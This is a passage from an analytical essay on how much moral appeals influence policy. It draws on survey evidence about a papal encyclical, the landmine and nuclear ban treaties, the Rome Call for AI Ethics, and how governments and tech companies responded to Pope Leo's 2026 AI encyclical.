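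*Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States* (Schonfeld and Winter-Levy, 2020) uses survey data from March and October 2015 to compare Catholics who went to church every week with everyone else. Support for action on climate change rose more among these Catholics. They also became more likely to call warming a religious issue, and the sceptics among them became more certain that it was happening. The evidence for these two changes is weaker, because chance alone would produce differences that large about 7 or 8 percent of the time. The method may underestimate the pope's influence, since the comparison group had heard him too.

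Schonfeld and Winter-Levy also found that support for action grew more with people's certainty about the facts than with their sense of religious duty. If the same is true of AI, a purely moral appeal like Leo's speech in December may persuade fewer people than clear evidence about what AI systems do.

People with strong political views follow the news and are more likely to hear of an encyclical, which weakens the evidence of polarisation. Li's team checked this with 602 people they interviewed twice. The 175 who first heard of the encyclical between the interviews did not become significantly more polarised, although a modest effect could go undetected in a group that small.

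The best-supported finding is therefore that concern rose modestly among regular churchgoers, though the rise may not have lasted. YouGov found a similar shift in its own poll, but warned that a government report on global temperatures had moved opinion just as much that January and that the report's effect had soon disappeared.

### The landmine ban of 1997

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. They argued that buried mines kill soldiers and children indiscriminately and can go on killing for decades after a war. Governments negotiating by consensus in Geneva agreed only on restrictions. In October 1996 Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, invited willing states to write a complete ban on anti-personnel mines and sign it within 14 months.

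Governments agreed on the text of the treaty banning antipersonnel landmines in September 1997. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won the Nobel Peace Prize three weeks later, so the prize can't have influenced the text, though it may have encouraged some of the 122 governments that signed in December. On the day the prize was announced, President Boris Yeltsin said Russia would sign too, but it never has.

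More than 160 states joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and the Holy See was among the earliest. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, and the legal trade has almost ended. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013. Some of that fall would have happened without the treaty, because long wars in Angola and Cambodia ended.

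American behaviour is better evidence that the ban created a stigma. The United States has used almost no anti-personnel mines since 1991, although no treaty forbids it to. But governments have kept to the ban most easily when they did not think they needed the weapon. The United States sent some mines to Ukraine in 2024, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced they were leaving the treaty because of the threat from Russia. Recorded casualties were above 6,000 again in 2024.

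### The nuclear ban of 2017

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), founded in 2007, copied much of this approach. It focused on what the weapons do to people and worked with governments that were ready to negotiate without the nuclear powers. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. The Holy See ratified the treaty that September, on the first possible day, and ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize in October.

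More than 70 states have since joined the treaty. All nine nuclear-armed states have stayed out, as have Japan and every member of NATO. The members had no nuclear weapons left to give up, and no country has dismantled a warhead because of the treaty. The most practical effect so far is that some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make the weapons. Supporters say a stigma takes decades to work, so it may be too early to judge.

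Landmines were cheap, dozens of countries had them, and most armies could manage without them, so a coalition without the great powers could still destroy millions of mines. Frontier AI is more like nuclear weapons, because a treaty without the United States and China would change very little. Autonomous weapons fall in between, because many countries can make them, as with mines, but generals value them far more.

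### The Rome Call for AI Ethics

The Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call on 28 February 2020. The first signatories included Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government. Jewish and Muslim leaders joined in 2023, and the network equipment company Cisco joined in 2024. Signatories promise to follow six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy.

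Nobody has the job of checking whether they do. The text provides for no audits, compulsory reports or penalties. Some of the promises would also be hard to audit. Transparency, for example, requires AI systems to be explainable, and Francis later told the G7 that even programmers can find this hard.

The Call singled out facial recognition as a technology that needs regulation, and companies' later decisions about it give a rough test of the Call's influence. In June 2020 IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a national law. Amazon, which unlike the other two had not signed the Call, announced a one-year pause on police use in the same week. All three acted during the protests over the police murder of George Floyd, which explain the timing much better than the Call does.

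### Praise and changed conduct since *Magnifica humanitas*

Politicians soon praised Leo's encyclical. US Vice President JD Vance said it sounded "very profound" (*Vance hails Pope Leo’s AI encyclical as ‘profound’*, 2026), though he had read only "bits and pieces" (Scanlon, *Vance says Pope Leo’s new encyclical ‘sounds very profound’*, 2026). McLellan (2026) reports that Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, read two paragraphs aloud at a press conference and that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said the text "lays a strong foundation". David Sacks, the Trump adviser, agreed that AI must serve human dignity but attacked the regulation Leo had asked for. The investor Peter Thiel said the pope was acting as a "Chinese communist agent".

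It is harder to find a government that acted differently because of an appeal. National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill* cites Catholic policy experts who said the encyclical was shaping talks about children's online safety and worker protections. Letters from Leo's *Pope Leo XIV’s New AI Encyclical Is Already Making a Dent* notes that within days of the encyclical's release, Trump signed an AI order he had earlier shelved. The timing is weak evidence of influence because, as with a before-and-after survey, something else could have caused the change. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution predicted that the encyclical would not drive legislation, and six months later no law has clearly resulted from it.

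After meeting Leo in August 2026, Ro Khanna, a congressman from Silicon Valley, wrote to the heads of eight companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, to try to get them to say what they would do. In the letter to Meta, Khanna (2026) asked which of its policies fit with human dignity and equality, how those principles affected its products and hiring, and whether it agreed with the pope about them. A company could answer the last question with just "yes", but the others require evidence. Replies were due by 1 September, and none of the eight companies seems to have published one.

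Interest within the tech industry has grown. In June, Father Philip Larrey, a philosopher who introduces technology executives to Church leaders, doubted that Silicon Valley was paying attention to Pope Leo's AI encyclical, according to Angelus' *Silicon Valley’s reaction to pope’s encyclical* (2026). By November, *Tech industry workers gather to read Pope Leo’s A.I. encyclical* (Dulle, 2026) reported three events where AI insiders of several religions and none had read it together. PBS News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (2026) describes executives asking faith leaders for advice.

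Not all of this began with Leo. Anthropic had already consulted 15 Christian leaders (National Catholic Reporter, *Why AI company Anthropic helping launch Pope Leo XIV’s encyclical*) and refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its models (Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia, 2026, *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto*).

At the encyclical's launch, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah admitted that every leading AI laboratory, including his own, has incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing (*Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical*, 2026). He asked for critics who would tell the laboratories when they fail, but did not commit Anthropic to any change. The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026) reports that he had considered withdrawing because he disagreed with Leo's position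 against AI consciousness. Futurism's *Eating and Having Cake* complained that Anthropic "appears to want it both ways", building models it calls potentially dangerous while asking for more oversight. The complaint is fair, although critics can also cite Olah's admission to hold the company to account.

The encyclical's clearest practical result was the July assembly on AI and nuclear war, which its organisers presented as a way of carrying out Leo's teaching. In Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026), the physics laureate Brian Schmidt says the Vatican brought together a group that arguably nobody else could have. The assembly led to another appeal, the Rome Declaration.

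By 5 December, three days after Leo spoke to the peace laureates, no company or government had announced a change of policy in response. That is a poor test of the speech, because he addressed his request to the laureates.

### What is a free promise worth?

Critics say that moral appeals place no burden on their signatories, and outsiders learn very little from a promise that is so easy to make. If 30 of 100 companies sincerely intend to follow a set of principles and signing carries no burden, all 100 may sign, and the chance that any one signatory is sincere is still 30 percent. If signatories had to admit auditors, perhaps all 30 sincere companies would sign but only seven of the others, which would raise the chance to 30 in 37, or 81 percent. Promises that carry no burden can even do harm if a government treats them as a reason to delay a law.

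Defenders reply that appeals set the terms on which governments later argue about treaties. Some evidence supports this. The preamble of the landmine treaty mentions "the role of public conscience" and names the campaign, and the preamble of the nuclear ban credits religious leaders among others. Article 36, a small British organisation, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and it is now standard in talks on autonomous weapons. Once governments accept such a phrase, they have to argue about what it requires, and campaigners can quote it back to them.

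However, these examples come from appeals that succeeded, and nobody keeps a list of the forgotten ones. Besides making appeals, the landmine campaigners have published the *Landmine Monitor* since 1999, a regular report on what governments are doing about mines, including those outside the treaty. The Vatican could ask every company that signed the Rome Call for a similar public report each year, and remove those that refused.
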